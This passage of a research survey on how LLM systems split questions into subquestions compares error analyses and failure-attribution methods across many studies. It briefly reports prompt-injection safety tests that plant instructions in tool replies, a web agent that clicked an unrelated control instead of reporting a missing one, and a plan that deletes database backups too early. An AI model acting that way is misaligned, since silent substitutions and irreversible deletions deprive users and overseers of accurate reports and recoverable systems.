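| Dice | 151 | 3–10% | 85–92% | 2–7% |
| Blackjack | 191 | 7–9% | 85–89% | 3–7% |

Answering errors made up 80% or more of the failures in 11 of the 12 combinations of game and model. Bad subquestions never made up more than 14%, and some of these percentages rest on very few cases, such as the 10% for dice, which comes from 4 failures out of 39. By the calculation, a system with many weak leaves would have a high share of answering errors like this. The share is little guide to how much harm a bad subquestion does, because each failure counts once regardless of how much reasoning it spoiled.

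Some of the answering errors could also count as bad subquestions. The most common kind, at 40% to 61% of all failures, was arithmetic where it didn't belong, such as treating card suits or chess pieces as numbers. If a model asks what the suits add up to and adds them correctly, its mistake is in the question. The researchers counted such cases as answering errors, which is reasonable if the model had first asked something sensible, like which pattern the winning hands share. But counting them as bad subquestions would make that group the largest in most of the 12 combinations.

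The effects of the attempted remedies also matched the error labels poorly. For bad subquestions, Jin and colleagues gave the models a three-stage template: identify the relevant objects, propose rules, and check the rules against the cases. For answering errors, they supplied worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and they limited each attempt to 1,000 tokens to stop the models from going on too long. The template helped most in chess and blackjack, although bad subquestions made up at most 9% of the failures in those games. In Texas Hold'em, where bad subquestions were most common, the worked examples helped more than the template.

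One explanation is that the template does more than improve the subquestions. Its last stage makes the model test each proposed rule, which would also catch a wrong answer to a good question. Combining all three remedies usually worked best, and in chess and dice it raised accuracy on several hidden rules by 20% to 40%, but sometimes it did no better than the best single remedy. The models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not describe current ones.

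### When a system recovers from a bad first split

Cai and colleagues conclude from the earl's case that no amount of good execution can make up for a flawed plan. This is true of the workers below the split, but a splitter that receives their results can revise the split.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that works this way. It handles texts too long for a model to read at once by storing them in a programming session. The root model writes code that looks at excerpts, divides the text and sends the pieces to other model calls. It then reads a shortened version of the output and writes more code. If the first split gives nonsense, the root model can try another before it answers.

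Zhang and colleagues studied how much the first split matters using OOLONG, a test in which the system must sort the entries in a long list into categories and count them. They varied the example runs in GPT-5's instructions and classified the first split in each new run. The system often recovered from a wrong first split, but the quality of that split still affected overall performance. Example runs improved both the first split and the final results, even when the examples came from an unrelated task.

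Advice about how to split made a larger difference on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of them, the recursive system built on it solved 50.6%, and that system with advice solved 65.6%.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive system | Recursive system with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
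| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

In mathematics and computer science, the system did worse than the model alone until it received the advice. Part of the advice was to copy each subproblem word for word and note which ones depend on which. It told the root to delegate the reasoning instead of writing its own program to solve the problem, which suggests that the root had often failed to delegate. The advice also required the root to check every answer before another subproblem used it, so the gain didn't come purely from better splits. Similar advice lowered the score of the plain model, which had no way to solve the parts separately, from 38.7% to 28.6%.

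The root can also discard good work. In one run, Qwen3-Coder had to list pairs of users who met certain conditions. In its first step, it divided the entries into batches, sent them to other calls for sorting, and assembled a full list. It then started over several times and finally ignored the list, returning a wrong answer it had written directly. If the sorting was accurate, this was a combination error. It did as much damage as a bad first split, because it wasted all the work done below the root.

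Letting the parts split their own questions gives the system more chances both to recover from errors and to make them. On the same task of listing pairs, GPT-5's score rose from 58.0 with one level of delegation to 76.0 with three. On OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 48.0 to 32.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to faulty code, which Qwen3-Coder often wrote and the calls below then wrote too. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated some of these experiments with other models, including DeepSeek v3.2, and also found that deeper delegation lowered accuracy. In one task, the system had to find a piece of information hidden in a long text. With two levels of delegation, some calls replied with constants from mathematics and physics, and one explained the "magic numbers" at which atomic nuclei are especially stable. The physics was real but unrelated to the text. The paper concludes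 that the model lost track of the text, but a worker could also give such a reply if its subquestion arrived without enough of the text.

### What a parent sees when a subtask returns

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a simpler design with only two operations: calling a fresh copy of the model on a subproblem and returning that copy's answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the calls as a stack of frames, where the model reads only the top frame. When a copy returns, the system deletes the copy's working and passes only the answer to the parent.

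Yang and colleagues point out that this limits how far errors spread. Suppose a worker looking for the earl's father considers two wrong men before settling on Alexander. In one long chain of reasoning, the two wrong names stay in view and may confuse later steps. In the recursive design, neither the parent nor the other workers see them. A wrong final answer still reaches the parent, however. The design contains mistakes that a worker corrects along the way, but it doesn't help when the question itself is wrong, because the worker will answer that question with no sign of a problem.

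Deleting the child's working can make a bad split harder to notice. In the basic design, the parent keeps neither the child's reasoning nor the subquestion, so it would see the name Anne Livingstone without the words that asked for the earl's mother. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues kept each subquestion next to its answer in the parent's text and showed every worker the original problem. A worker that can read the original problem has at least a chance of noticing that its own question doesn't fit.

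That experiment used logic puzzles in which the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every condition. A small model, trained on examples of the procedure, picked a variable and called a copy of itself to check whether the puzzle had a solution with that variable true. If not, it tried false. It reached 98% accuracy on easy puzzles, 95% on medium ones, and 64% on hard ones, which it hadn't seen in training. The split is always sound, because every variable is either true or false. The results show that a model can carry out a deep series of splits, but they don't test what happens when it has to find a good split.

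A second experiment, on a 4 × 4 Go board, shows how often a model can reach the right answer through invalid steps. A model that reasoned in a single chain named the right outcome for 96.9% of the positions. When Yang and colleagues also required every step to be valid, its score dropped to 81.6%. The recursive model's score dropped only from 99.2% to 96.9%.

A system can recover from a bad split only if it can still undo what it has done. When the subtasks are questions, a bad split at worst wastes work, and the splitter can start again. An agent that changes files or databases may not be able to. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that later steps in long tasks depend heavily on earlier ones and that recovery options shrink as the task proceeds. In one of its examples, a plan deletes a database's backups too early. The agent may realise its mistake a few steps later and write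 a better plan, but it will have to carry out that plan without the backups.

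## How can one tell whether the split or an answer was at fault?

A household can't tell from a wrong total whether somebody missed a receipt or nobody asked about the insurance, and the two mistakes need different repairs. Researchers use the term "attribution" for tracing a failure to its cause. They can read the record of a failed run and label the cause, look for the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, or replace one part of the system with a known good version and measure what changes.

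### Reading failed runs

The simplest method is to collect records of failed runs and have a person or a language model label each one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, describes a well-known scheme called MAST, which sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into 14 types and covers more than 1,600 runs. Other schemes sort failures by the part of the system where they occurred. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) assigns each failure to the plan, the handoff between planner and worker, execution or verification.

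Any recorded run can be read and its faults labeled, but a label shows only that a fault was present, not that it caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that verification failures, one of the MAST types, also appear often in successful runs. If 30% of failed runs contain a vague subquestion and so do 30% of successful ones, vague subquestions probably don't explain the failures.

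The choice of tasks can also determine the percentages. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined safety tests in which attackers plant harmful instructions in material that an agent reads. The tests' designers had put the instructions in replies from outside services in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. Such replies carried the instructions in 84.9% of successful attacks, which therefore doesn't show that they are especially dangerous. Similarly, a collection of failures from tasks that are hard to divide would exaggerate split errors.

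One can also grade the split before anyone acts on it, as Sun and colleagues do in their planning benchmark, so that the outcome can't bias the grade. They suggest that if a model's plans score well but the system still fails, the execution is probably at fault.

### Finding the step that would have saved the run

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When and a stricter definition of blame. A mistaken step is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and continued from there. When several steps meet this condition, the earliest gets the blame. If R(t) is the run that would have followed a correction at step t, the blamed step is

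t* = the smallest t for which R(t) succeeds.

In the search for the earl's grandmother, the small splitter asked for Hugh's mother instead of his father. Correcting that subquestion would have led to the right answer. Correcting the next one probably would have too, since the splitter could still have asked for the father and then for his mother. Even the model that wrote the final answer could have gotten it right by writing "Margaret Montgomerie".

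Choosing the earliest step gives a sensible result here, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the choice as following the benchmark's annotation protocol. *DCFA* (2026) defends the earliest step as the most useful place to make a repair. Because the split usually comes before the answers, this choice also biases the results toward faulting the split when correcting either would have worked.

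Sometimes no single step passes the test. Suppose the splitter forgets the insurance and the worker on food reports 5,000 instead of 6,000, for a total of 19,400. Correcting the food figure alone gives 20,400 and correcting the split alone gives 21,000, but the true total is 22,000. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, define the cause in such cases as the smallest set of steps that, corrected together, would give the right result. In practice they mostly look for a single step, and they acknowledge that this may not suit failures in which several errors interact.

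Most attribution tools never carry out the correction. The judge in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for example, is a language model that reads the log and estimates which step would pass the test. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs the test by editing the plan or an instruction at the suspected step, keeping everything before it, and rerunning the system from there. A successful rerun supports the suspicion, and a rerun that fails even though the system followed the edit refutes it. The reruns settled 30% to 60% of the suspicions, depending on how hard the tasks were. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each save the same run. *REFLECT* (2026) also uses the result of each rerun to revise the original diagnosis.

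A successful edit does not prove that the split was at fault, because a rewritten instruction can work around a weak worker. Ma and colleagues' tool edits only plans and instructions, since improving a worker's abilities would usually mean changing the system itself. Treating all its successful edits as evidence of a bad split would therefore overstate the number of split errors.

Reruns can also mislead when a snapshot omits part of the system's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored them and continued. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail, and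 restoring that position removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final grade in this test, but an experimenter can't know that in advance without comparing an unedited rerun with the original run.

One way to be certain of a failure's cause is to insert the error deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) produced 12,326 failures this way, by replaying successful runs exactly up to some point and then inserting an error. The inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

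### Replacing one part with a known good version

The third method measures a system over many questions. For example, in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents that received plans written by people still succeeded only 36.4% of the time, so the plans can't have been the only problem. A full version of the experiment needs four runs over the same questions. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, with these results:

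| Split | Answers to the subquestions | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| System's own | System's own | 50 |
| Known good | System's own | 65 |
| System's own | Known good | 70 |
| Known good | Known good | 100 |

The last row shows that combining never goes wrong in this example. If it were 90, the other 10 failures would be combination errors.

The system fails on 50 questions, and the number of failures attributed to splitting depends on which fix is made first. Supplying good splits first raises the score from 50 to 65, which suggests that splitting caused 15 failures. Supplying good answers first raises the score to 70, and adding good splits then raises it to 100, which suggests 30.

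| Order of repair | Gain from better splits | Gain from better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Splits first | 15 | 35 |
| Answers first | 30 | 20 |
| Average of the two | 22.5 | 27.5 |

Each row adds up to 50 and correctly describes the same system. The two repairs gain 15 and 20 separately but 50 together, because some questions have both a bad split and bad answers. Those questions need both repairs, so whichever repair is made second gets the credit for them. The average over all orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is a fair way to divide the credit. But it gives each repair half of the shared gain by convention, so the 22.5 it assigns to splitting is not a count of failures that splitting caused.

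This kind of interaction is normal, because a run usually needs both a sound split and right answers. If the two faults occurred independently, a system that gets 65 of 100 right with good splits and 70 with good answers would get about 45 right with neither repair (0.65 × 0.70), close to the 50 here. The share of failures due to splitting would have a single value if the two repairs never overlapped. For example, if the system started at 65 and good splits raised it to 80 while good answers raised it to 85, splitting would account for 15 failures in either order.

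Which number to use depends on the decision. A team with time for only one repair should compare 15 with 20 and work on the answers. A team that expects the next model to answer nearly every subquestion correctly should use the 30, which is the gain to expect from better splits with that model.

The four totals don't show which questions each repair fixed. For example, 15 questions could need only a better split, 20 only better answers, and 15 both. The totals would be the same if 10 needed only a better split, 15 needed only better answers, 5 could be fixed by either, and 20 needed both. The experimenters therefore have to keep the result for each question. They also have to check whether a repair makes a correct final answer wrong. When an overstated food bill happens to cancel out the forgotten insurance, adding the insurance question changes the correct final answer to 23,600.

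Good replacement splits and answers are hard to make. To test the system's own splits with good answers, somebody has to find the true answer to every subquestion the system produces, including the odd ones. A supplied split is easier to prepare but may give away part of the answer. For a question about the earl's grandmother, the subquestion "Who was Alexander Montgomerie's mother?" already names the earl's father, so any gain from supplying it isn't purely due to better splitting.

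The parts can also affect each other while the system runs. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes a system that generates a video of a task, such as cooking, one step at a time and plans each step from the scene it has just generated. Poor execution leads to poor planning, so improving the execution also improves the plans.

### Cases that could go either way

Some failures cannot be clearly attributed to the split or the answer, even when all the facts are known. For example, a better planner would have divided the combined query about the melting points of copper and tin, but a better search agent could have answered it whole. In a replacement experiment, fixing either the split or the answer would correct the result. Under the earliest-step rule, the planner is at fault, but a person reading the log could reasonably blame either.

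If the system gets a new search agent that can handle both metals, the error disappears even though the split hasn't changed. An estimate of the split's share of failures therefore applies only to the answerer it was measured with. This also complicates experiments that supply the split. If an expert writes subquestions that suit another expert, a small model may fail on them, and the experimenters may wrongly conclude that splitting wasn't the problem.

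A wrong answer can also hide a bad split. In the household with the total of 19,400, a reviewer who checks the bank statements will find the mistake in the food figure, record a leaf error and stop there. If each run gets only one label, the statistics will not include the missing insurance question. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a bad first subquestion and stops there will miss any wrong answers beneath it.

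Often both the planner and the worker make mistakes. In one log that Ma and colleagues reviewed, the planner told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. Instead of reporting this, the agent clicked on an unrelated one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, use a rule of thumb for cases where the two get stuck in a loop. If the planner keeps issuing essentially the same command despite repeated errors, they blame the planner. If it tries new approaches and the worker keeps failing, they blame the worker. The rule is easy to apply, but it judges the planner by how it responded to the errors, and the planner's original instruction may still have caused them.

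### How reliable the labels are

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, each labeled by humans with the responsible agent and the decisive step. About two-thirds of the logs average 9 steps, and the rest average about 50. In the original tests, the best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Models named the agent more accurately when they read the whole log at once, but found the step more accurately when they went through the log piece by piece.

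Some of this poor performance came from the instructions. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and reminded the model of the guidance the human annotators had followed, which raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long logs from 6% to 24%. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, had a model flag suspicious steps, then choose among all the steps with those flags in view. It found the right step in 27.8% of long logs and 33.3% of short ones. But when they flagged steps at random, the model still found the right one in 31.8% of short logs, about twice as often as without flags. The model's choice of which steps to flag therefore accounts for little of the gain on short logs but much of it on long ones, where random flags gave 14.8%.

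Two systems from 2026 did better by tracing how errors spread. CHIEF, by Wang and colleagues, rebuilds the log as a graph of subtasks, agents and steps, and writes down what each subtask should have produced. It then works backward from subtasks that fell short and checks whether each suspicious step introduced the error or inherited it. FALAT, by Rafi and colleagues, predicts how the task should go without looking at the intermediate steps, because a run can be consistent after an early mistake. It then traces how the suspicious steps depend on each other and judges whether correcting each of the top candidates would have given the right result. Both systems reason about corrections without running them.

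| | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| One reading of the whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF, original test | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| CHIEF, repeated for comparison with FALAT | 50.0% | 10.3% | 52.0% | 30.0% |
| FALAT | 73.0% | 29.1% | 59.7% | 38.0% |

The last three rows use DeepSeek-V3.2, and the first three come from tests in which the judge didn't know the right answer to the task. With MiniMax 2.5 instead, FALAT found the right step in 46.0% of short logs. FALAT is far ahead of CHIEF's results in the repeated test, but on long logs it is roughly level with CHIEF's original results. Wang and colleagues used the model's extended reasoning mode, which may explain part of the gap. There are only 58 long logs, so each one counts for 1.7 percentage points.

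Both systems still miss the labelled step in about 70% of long logs, though FALAT comes within five steps about half the time. The benchmark's annotators were also unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and Ma and colleagues questioned the labels in 14 of the 29 cases they reviewed. In 9 of these, the system had tried several plans in one session, each with its own mistake. In 7, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases and in 7% of the doubtful ones.

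*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the pessimism about automated attribution came mainly from the design of the benchmarks. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts disagreed partly because people expect different strategies. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code.

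In and colleagues therefore have a model read each log three times and rank the steps by how often it marks them. They score how well this ranking matches the experts' from 0 to 1, with most weight on the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on logs from hand-built systems and 0.79 on logs from automatically built ones. Random guessing scored 0.13 and 0.31, respectively.

These results make a good case against forcing every failure into one label, but they don't show that models can find causes. The experts marked steps that looked faulty to them, and nobody tested whether correcting those steps would have made the run succeed. Some of the disagreement may also come from expert error. A ranked list of possible causes helps a developer who can try each in turn, but it is less useful for estimating how often the split was at fault.

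Even a fairly accurate judge can misestimate how often the splitter is at fault. Suppose the splitter is at fault in 20 of 100 failures, and a judge labels any failure correctly 75% of the time, which is about how often the best systems name the right agent. The judge will correctly blame the splitter in 15 of those 20 cases and wrongly blame it in 20 of the other 80, so it will report 35 split errors instead of 20.

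### When every subtask has a known answer

Much of this uncertainty goes away if the experimenters know the right answer to each subtask. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, ran a pilot study of this kind on value-added tax for sales, many of them across borders. Each case requires five decisions:

1. what kind of goods or services the sale involves
2. which country's tax applies
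3. the rate
4. whether an exemption applies
5. whether the "reverse charge" applies, which means that the customer accounts for the tax instead of the supplier

A conventional program generated 40 cases and the right answer to each decision. Santos kept the five decisions, the tools and the model the same, and varied only how many workers shared the decisions. Each arrangement ran five times on every case, or 200 times in all. Santos then sorted the 219 wrong runs by their earliest wrong decision.

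| Arrangement | Right | Wrong runs | Country first | Rate first | Reverse charge first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no coordinator | 75.5% | 49 | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| One worker with a coordinator | 72.0% | 56 | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 34 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 34 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 46 | 6 | 1 | 39 |

The goods and the exemption were never the first error. Agents that handled everything often chose the wrong country. With five workers, the country was rarely the problem, but 39 of the 46 failures first appeared at the reverse charge, which depends on all the earlier decisions. The worker who made that decision saw the invoice lines and the earlier results but not the rest of the case, so some of these failures may come from lost context. The pattern also partly reflects sorting failures by their first error, since a run that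 gets the country wrong can't count as a reverse-charge failure even if that decision was wrong too.

The differences in accuracy are uncertain. Two workers beat one by 11 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21, and beat five by 6 points, with an interval that includes zero. None of Santos's main planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When Santos replaced one subtask's result with a false but correctly formatted one, accuracy fell in every arrangement, and most when the work was divided among many workers.

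The pilot locates wrong answers precisely, but it can't detect a bad split, because the same program supplied both the five decisions and the final answers. If the list had left out the exemption check, some runs would have ended in the wrong tax even though every listed decision was right, and the table would have needed another column for them. A run in that column is a split error if the combiner followed its rule.

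## What share of failures do error analyses blame on the split?

Researchers who build a system that splits questions often read a sample of its failures and sort them by cause, though this doesn't prove that the cause they chose produced the failure. The share they blame on the split ranges from 4% to 47%. Much of that range comes from differences in how hard the subquestions were to answer and how the researchers drew their categories.

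Five of the analyses concern systems from 2019 to 2023, whose models were far weaker than current ones. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, had people do the answering instead of their system. Dua, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions*, tested a system that chooses each subquestion after seeing the previous answer. The system in *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) splits each question five times and answers it from all five attempts. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions*, arranged the subquestions in a tree. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Tree for Answering Complex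 Questions over Knowledge Bases*, used the split as a guide for writing database queries.

The other four are more recent. *PRoH* (Zai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) and *When RAG Meets Query Planning* (2026) both describe systems that plan a set of subquestions, some of which depend on others, and look up the answers. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a scheme for classifying the failures of groups of agents. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that tests agents on tasks of increasing length.

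| Analysis | Failures read | Split | Answering | Combining | Neither, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, 2019 (DecompRC) | 15 | 47%, faulty subquestions | 20%, human mistakes | no category | 33%, scoring or a confusing question |
| Dua and colleagues, 2022, prompted model | 50 | 30%, wrong next question | 40%, wrong answers | no category | 28%, unfamiliar type of reasoning |
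| Dua and colleagues, 2022, fine-tuned model | 50 | 30%, wrong next question | 22%, wrong answers | no category | 46%, unfamiliar type of reasoning |
| Yoran and colleagues, 2023 (MCR) | 700 | 17%, decomposition | 24%, retrieval | 28%, explanation or final answer | 15%, contradictory subanswers; 21%, valid answers |
| Cao and colleagues, 2023 (ProbTree) | 150 | 12%, decomposition | 11%, retrieval | 11%, wrong choice among candidate answers | 9%, reasoning; 57%, scoring or dataset faults |
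| Huang and colleagues, 2023 (QDTQA) | 100 | 5%, decomposition | 51%, names and relations | 44%, query structure | none |
| Zai and colleagues, 2026 (PRoH) | not reported | 33%, planning | at most 8%, retrieval | 43%, final answer | the rest, two other stages |
| *When RAG Meets Query Planning*, 2026 (PlanRAG) | – | 36%, planning | 32%, retrieval | 32%, inconsistent reasoning or final synthesis | none |
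| Cemri and colleagues, 2025 (MAST) | over 200 runs | no separate category | no separate category | no separate category | 42%, specification; 37%, coordination; 21%, checking |
| *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, 2026 (HORIZON) | over 3,100 runs | part of "planning error" | part of several categories | no category | share of planning and memory failures grows with length |

Several categories fit these columns only loosely. The row for Yoran and colleagues adds up to more than 100% because they could put a failure in more than one category.

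### The better the answering, the larger the split's share

Min and colleagues used HotpotQA, a set of questions that mostly need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Their system used BERT, an early language model that could pick a phrase out of a paragraph but couldn't count or calculate. To see how well the splits would work with a better answerer, they replaced BERT with people on 50 questions. Annotators had marked which words of each question belonged to the first subquestion, and a program turned the marks into two subquestions. The people answering saw the subquestions without the original question and could use only one paragraph for each.

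They failed on 15 of the 50. Three of these failures were their own mistakes. In another five, the reference answer was wrong, the person's answer matched it only partly, or the question was confusing. The split was at fault in the other seven. In three of those, the first subquestion had several correct answers, in two the split left out information, and in two a subquestion still needed more than one paragraph.

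For example, one question asks which animal races for a national title during a post-season college football game. The first subquestion asks for a post-season college football game, and the second asks which animal races there. Several games fit the first subquestion, but only one has an animal race, so the first subquestion alone doesn't identify the right game.

The split's share is high here mainly because the people left so few other failures. Seven of the 50 questions (14%) had faulty splits, even though human annotators had produced the splits. With only 15 failures in the sample, the 95% interval for the split's share (7 of 15) runs from 21% to 73%.

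Huang and colleagues blamed the split for only 5 of 100 failures. Their system used T5-base, a small model, to translate questions into queries for Freebase, a large database of facts. One question asks which home of the Florida Marlins is also the birthplace of a notable athlete who began their career in 1997. The system splits this question by inserting markers that show where each description of the place starts and where the inner question about the athlete starts and ends. It never changes the question's words, so it can't lose a condition or substitute a different one.

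The leaves were much harder for this model. It had to match phrases such as "home of the Florida Marlins" to the right team and relation in the database, and mistakes of this kind caused 51 of the failures. The system answered 68% of the questions correctly, so 5% of its failures is fewer than two questions in every hundred.

The remaining 44 failures are harder to classify. In these, the final query had the wrong structure. This sometimes happened even when the split was right, because the model received the split as a hint and didn't have to follow it. Ignoring a sound split looks like a combination error. But a database query is itself a set of conditions with a rule for joining them, so one could also call the query the real split, which would raise the split's share of failures from 5% to 49%.

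### What the questions demand

Yoran and colleagues give the best evidence that the choice of questions matters. They read 100 of one system's failures on each of seven question sets and sorted them all into the same categories. The model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which scored 57 out of 100 on HotpotQA and 39 on Fermi, the hardest set.

| Question set | An example asks | Decomposition | Retrieval | Valid answer |
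|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | how many high fives LeBron James has given or received | 39% | 20% | 6% |
| StrategyQA | whether Arnold Schwarzenegger can deadlift a black rhinoceros | 24% | 8% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | the home city of a musician whose first album shares its title with a Hitchcock film | 24% | 24% | 33% |
| Feverous | whether two claims about a composer's life are true | 14% | 34% | 7% |
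| Bamboogle | the top speed of the third fastest bird | 8% | 32% | 26% |
| QuaRTz | whether draining a rice field in winter leads to more crops or fewer | 6% | 13% | 14% |
| 2WikiMQA | where Isabella of Bourbon's father died | 4% | 35% | 39% |

The question about Isabella of Bourbon nearly states its two steps of finding her father and then finding where he died. The question about high fives doesn't indicate what to ask, so the splitter has to supply sub-questions such as the number of games and the number of high fives per game, much as the splitter in the budget example has to supply insurance. QuaRTz also leaves its reasoning steps unstated but has few split errors, because the system averaged only 1.2 steps on these questions and so had little splitting to do.

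HotpotQA questions usually state their steps, yet the split was at fault in 24% of the failures. Cao and colleagues suggest that these questions are harder to divide because their sentence structure is complicated. They also found more split errors on HotpotQA (16%) than on 2WikiMQA (8%), which is some evidence that the difference comes from the questions rather than from one group's labelling.

The decomposition category doesn't consist purely of split errors, though. Yoran and colleagues used it when none of the five attempts contained the reasoning steps needed for the answer, so a bad split didn't count if another attempt had the right steps. This makes the share smaller than it would be for a system that splits each question once. The category also includes leaf errors in which the system found the right evidence but the model ignored it and made up a subanswer, and these make the share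 larger.

The split also accounts for a small share of failures in some tasks that give weak models many chances to reason badly. In Jin and colleagues' games with hidden rules, bad subquestions never accounted for more than 14% of failures.

### How the total changes the share

Cao and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, and read 50 failures from each of three question sets. Of these 150 failures, 85 were not the system's fault. In some, the system's answer used another name for the right person or place. In others, the question had several correct answers but the dataset listed only one, or the reference answer was wrong.

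The split was at fault in 18 of the 150 cases (12%), or 28% of the 65 genuine failures. In another 17 of those failures, the search found no relevant text. A developer who treats the search engine as a separate tool and wants to compare only the model's own mistakes would exclude these 17, which raises the split's share to 38% (18 of 48).

These 18 also leave out bad splits that the system recovered from. At each point in the tree, it compares an answer built from the subanswers with one from retrieved text and one from the model's memory, and picks the one it is most confident in. For example, one question asks which Canadian rock band released "Counterparts" and had a drummer in the Modern Drummer Hall of Fame. The first subquestion led to Rush, and the second asked which of the band's drummers was in the hall of fame. A simpler version of the system, which returns its last subanswer, answered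 Neil Peart. The full system, which still had the original question to work from, answered Rush.

The number of failures can also shrink while the split's share stays the same. Dua and colleagues compared two versions of their system on DROP, a set of questions about passages that often require counting or arithmetic. The first version gave a few examples to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the second used T5 after further training on worked examples. The first scored 30.8 out of 100 on F1, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers, and the second scored 51.3. Treating the missing points as failures gives a rough estimate of how many questions each kind of fault made the system miss.

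| Points lost out of 100 | Prompted GPT-J | Fine-tuned T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a subquestion | 28 | 11 |
| Wrong next subquestion | 21 | 15 |
| Unfamiliar type of reasoning | 19 | 22 |
| All failures | 69 | 49 |

Wrong subquestions made up 30% of the failures in both versions, but the fine-tuned version probably made nearly a third fewer of these mistakes. With 50 failures per version, each 30% has a 95% interval of 18% to 45%, so the change could be larger or smaller.

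The third row probably contains many split errors too. It covers questions that need a kind of reasoning missing from the training examples, such as which two quarters Stephen Gostkowski kicked only one field goal in. The fine-tuned model split this question into two subquestions, first what all his field goals were and then which quarter he kicked the 38-yard one in, and gave that quarter as its answer. Even correct answers to both subquestions wouldn't answer the original question. If every failure in this row is a split error, split errors' share of failures rises to 58% for the prompted version and 76% for the fine-tuned one.

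Dua and colleagues also read 50 correct answers from each version and found faulty splits in 12% and 4% of them. Most of these splits repeated the original question. For example, the model could ask who made the longest field goal and get the right answer if the passage mentioned only one field goal. Such a split is sound but useless, so not all of these faults match the definition of a split error.

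### One failure, several possible labels

Some failures contain more than one fault, such as one run with a bad split and two wrong answers. The question asked how many of the personnel were not civil servants, and the prompted GPT-J again repeated it as its first subquestion. It got the answer 1,176, which was the number who were civil servants. It then asked for the difference between 100 and 1,176, because the word "not" had led the system to choose examples that subtract a percentage from 100. It calculated this difference as 1,111, although it is 1,076. The correct answer to the original question was 1,058, from 2,234 personnel minus 1,176 civil servants.

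A case from Zai and colleagues could go into any of three categories. Their system, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, looks up answers in a network of facts taken from documents. The question asked for a condition that involves heart damage, is influenced by high blood pressure, and often requires two kinds of drug, beta-blockers and RAS blockers. The expected answer was myocardial infarction, or heart attack.

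The system's first subquestion asked for a condition with heart damage influenced by high blood pressure, but left out the drugs. The system found hypertension-mediated organ damage, a broader term that fits this description. It then looked up the condition's common treatments and got a list that included RAS blockers but not beta-blockers. In the last step, it still accepted the condition, and its explanation wrongly listed beta-blockers among the treatments.

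Zai and colleagues present this as a failure of the reasoning stage, which answers the subquestions in order and revises the plan along the way. But it was also a split error, because the first subquestion had more than one good answer, like the one about the football game, and a combination error, because the last step ignored evidence against its answer. This system's final stage writes an answer for each completed plan and chooses between them, so it can catch earlier mistakes. That may be one reason why it gets 43% of the blame, against 33% for planning.

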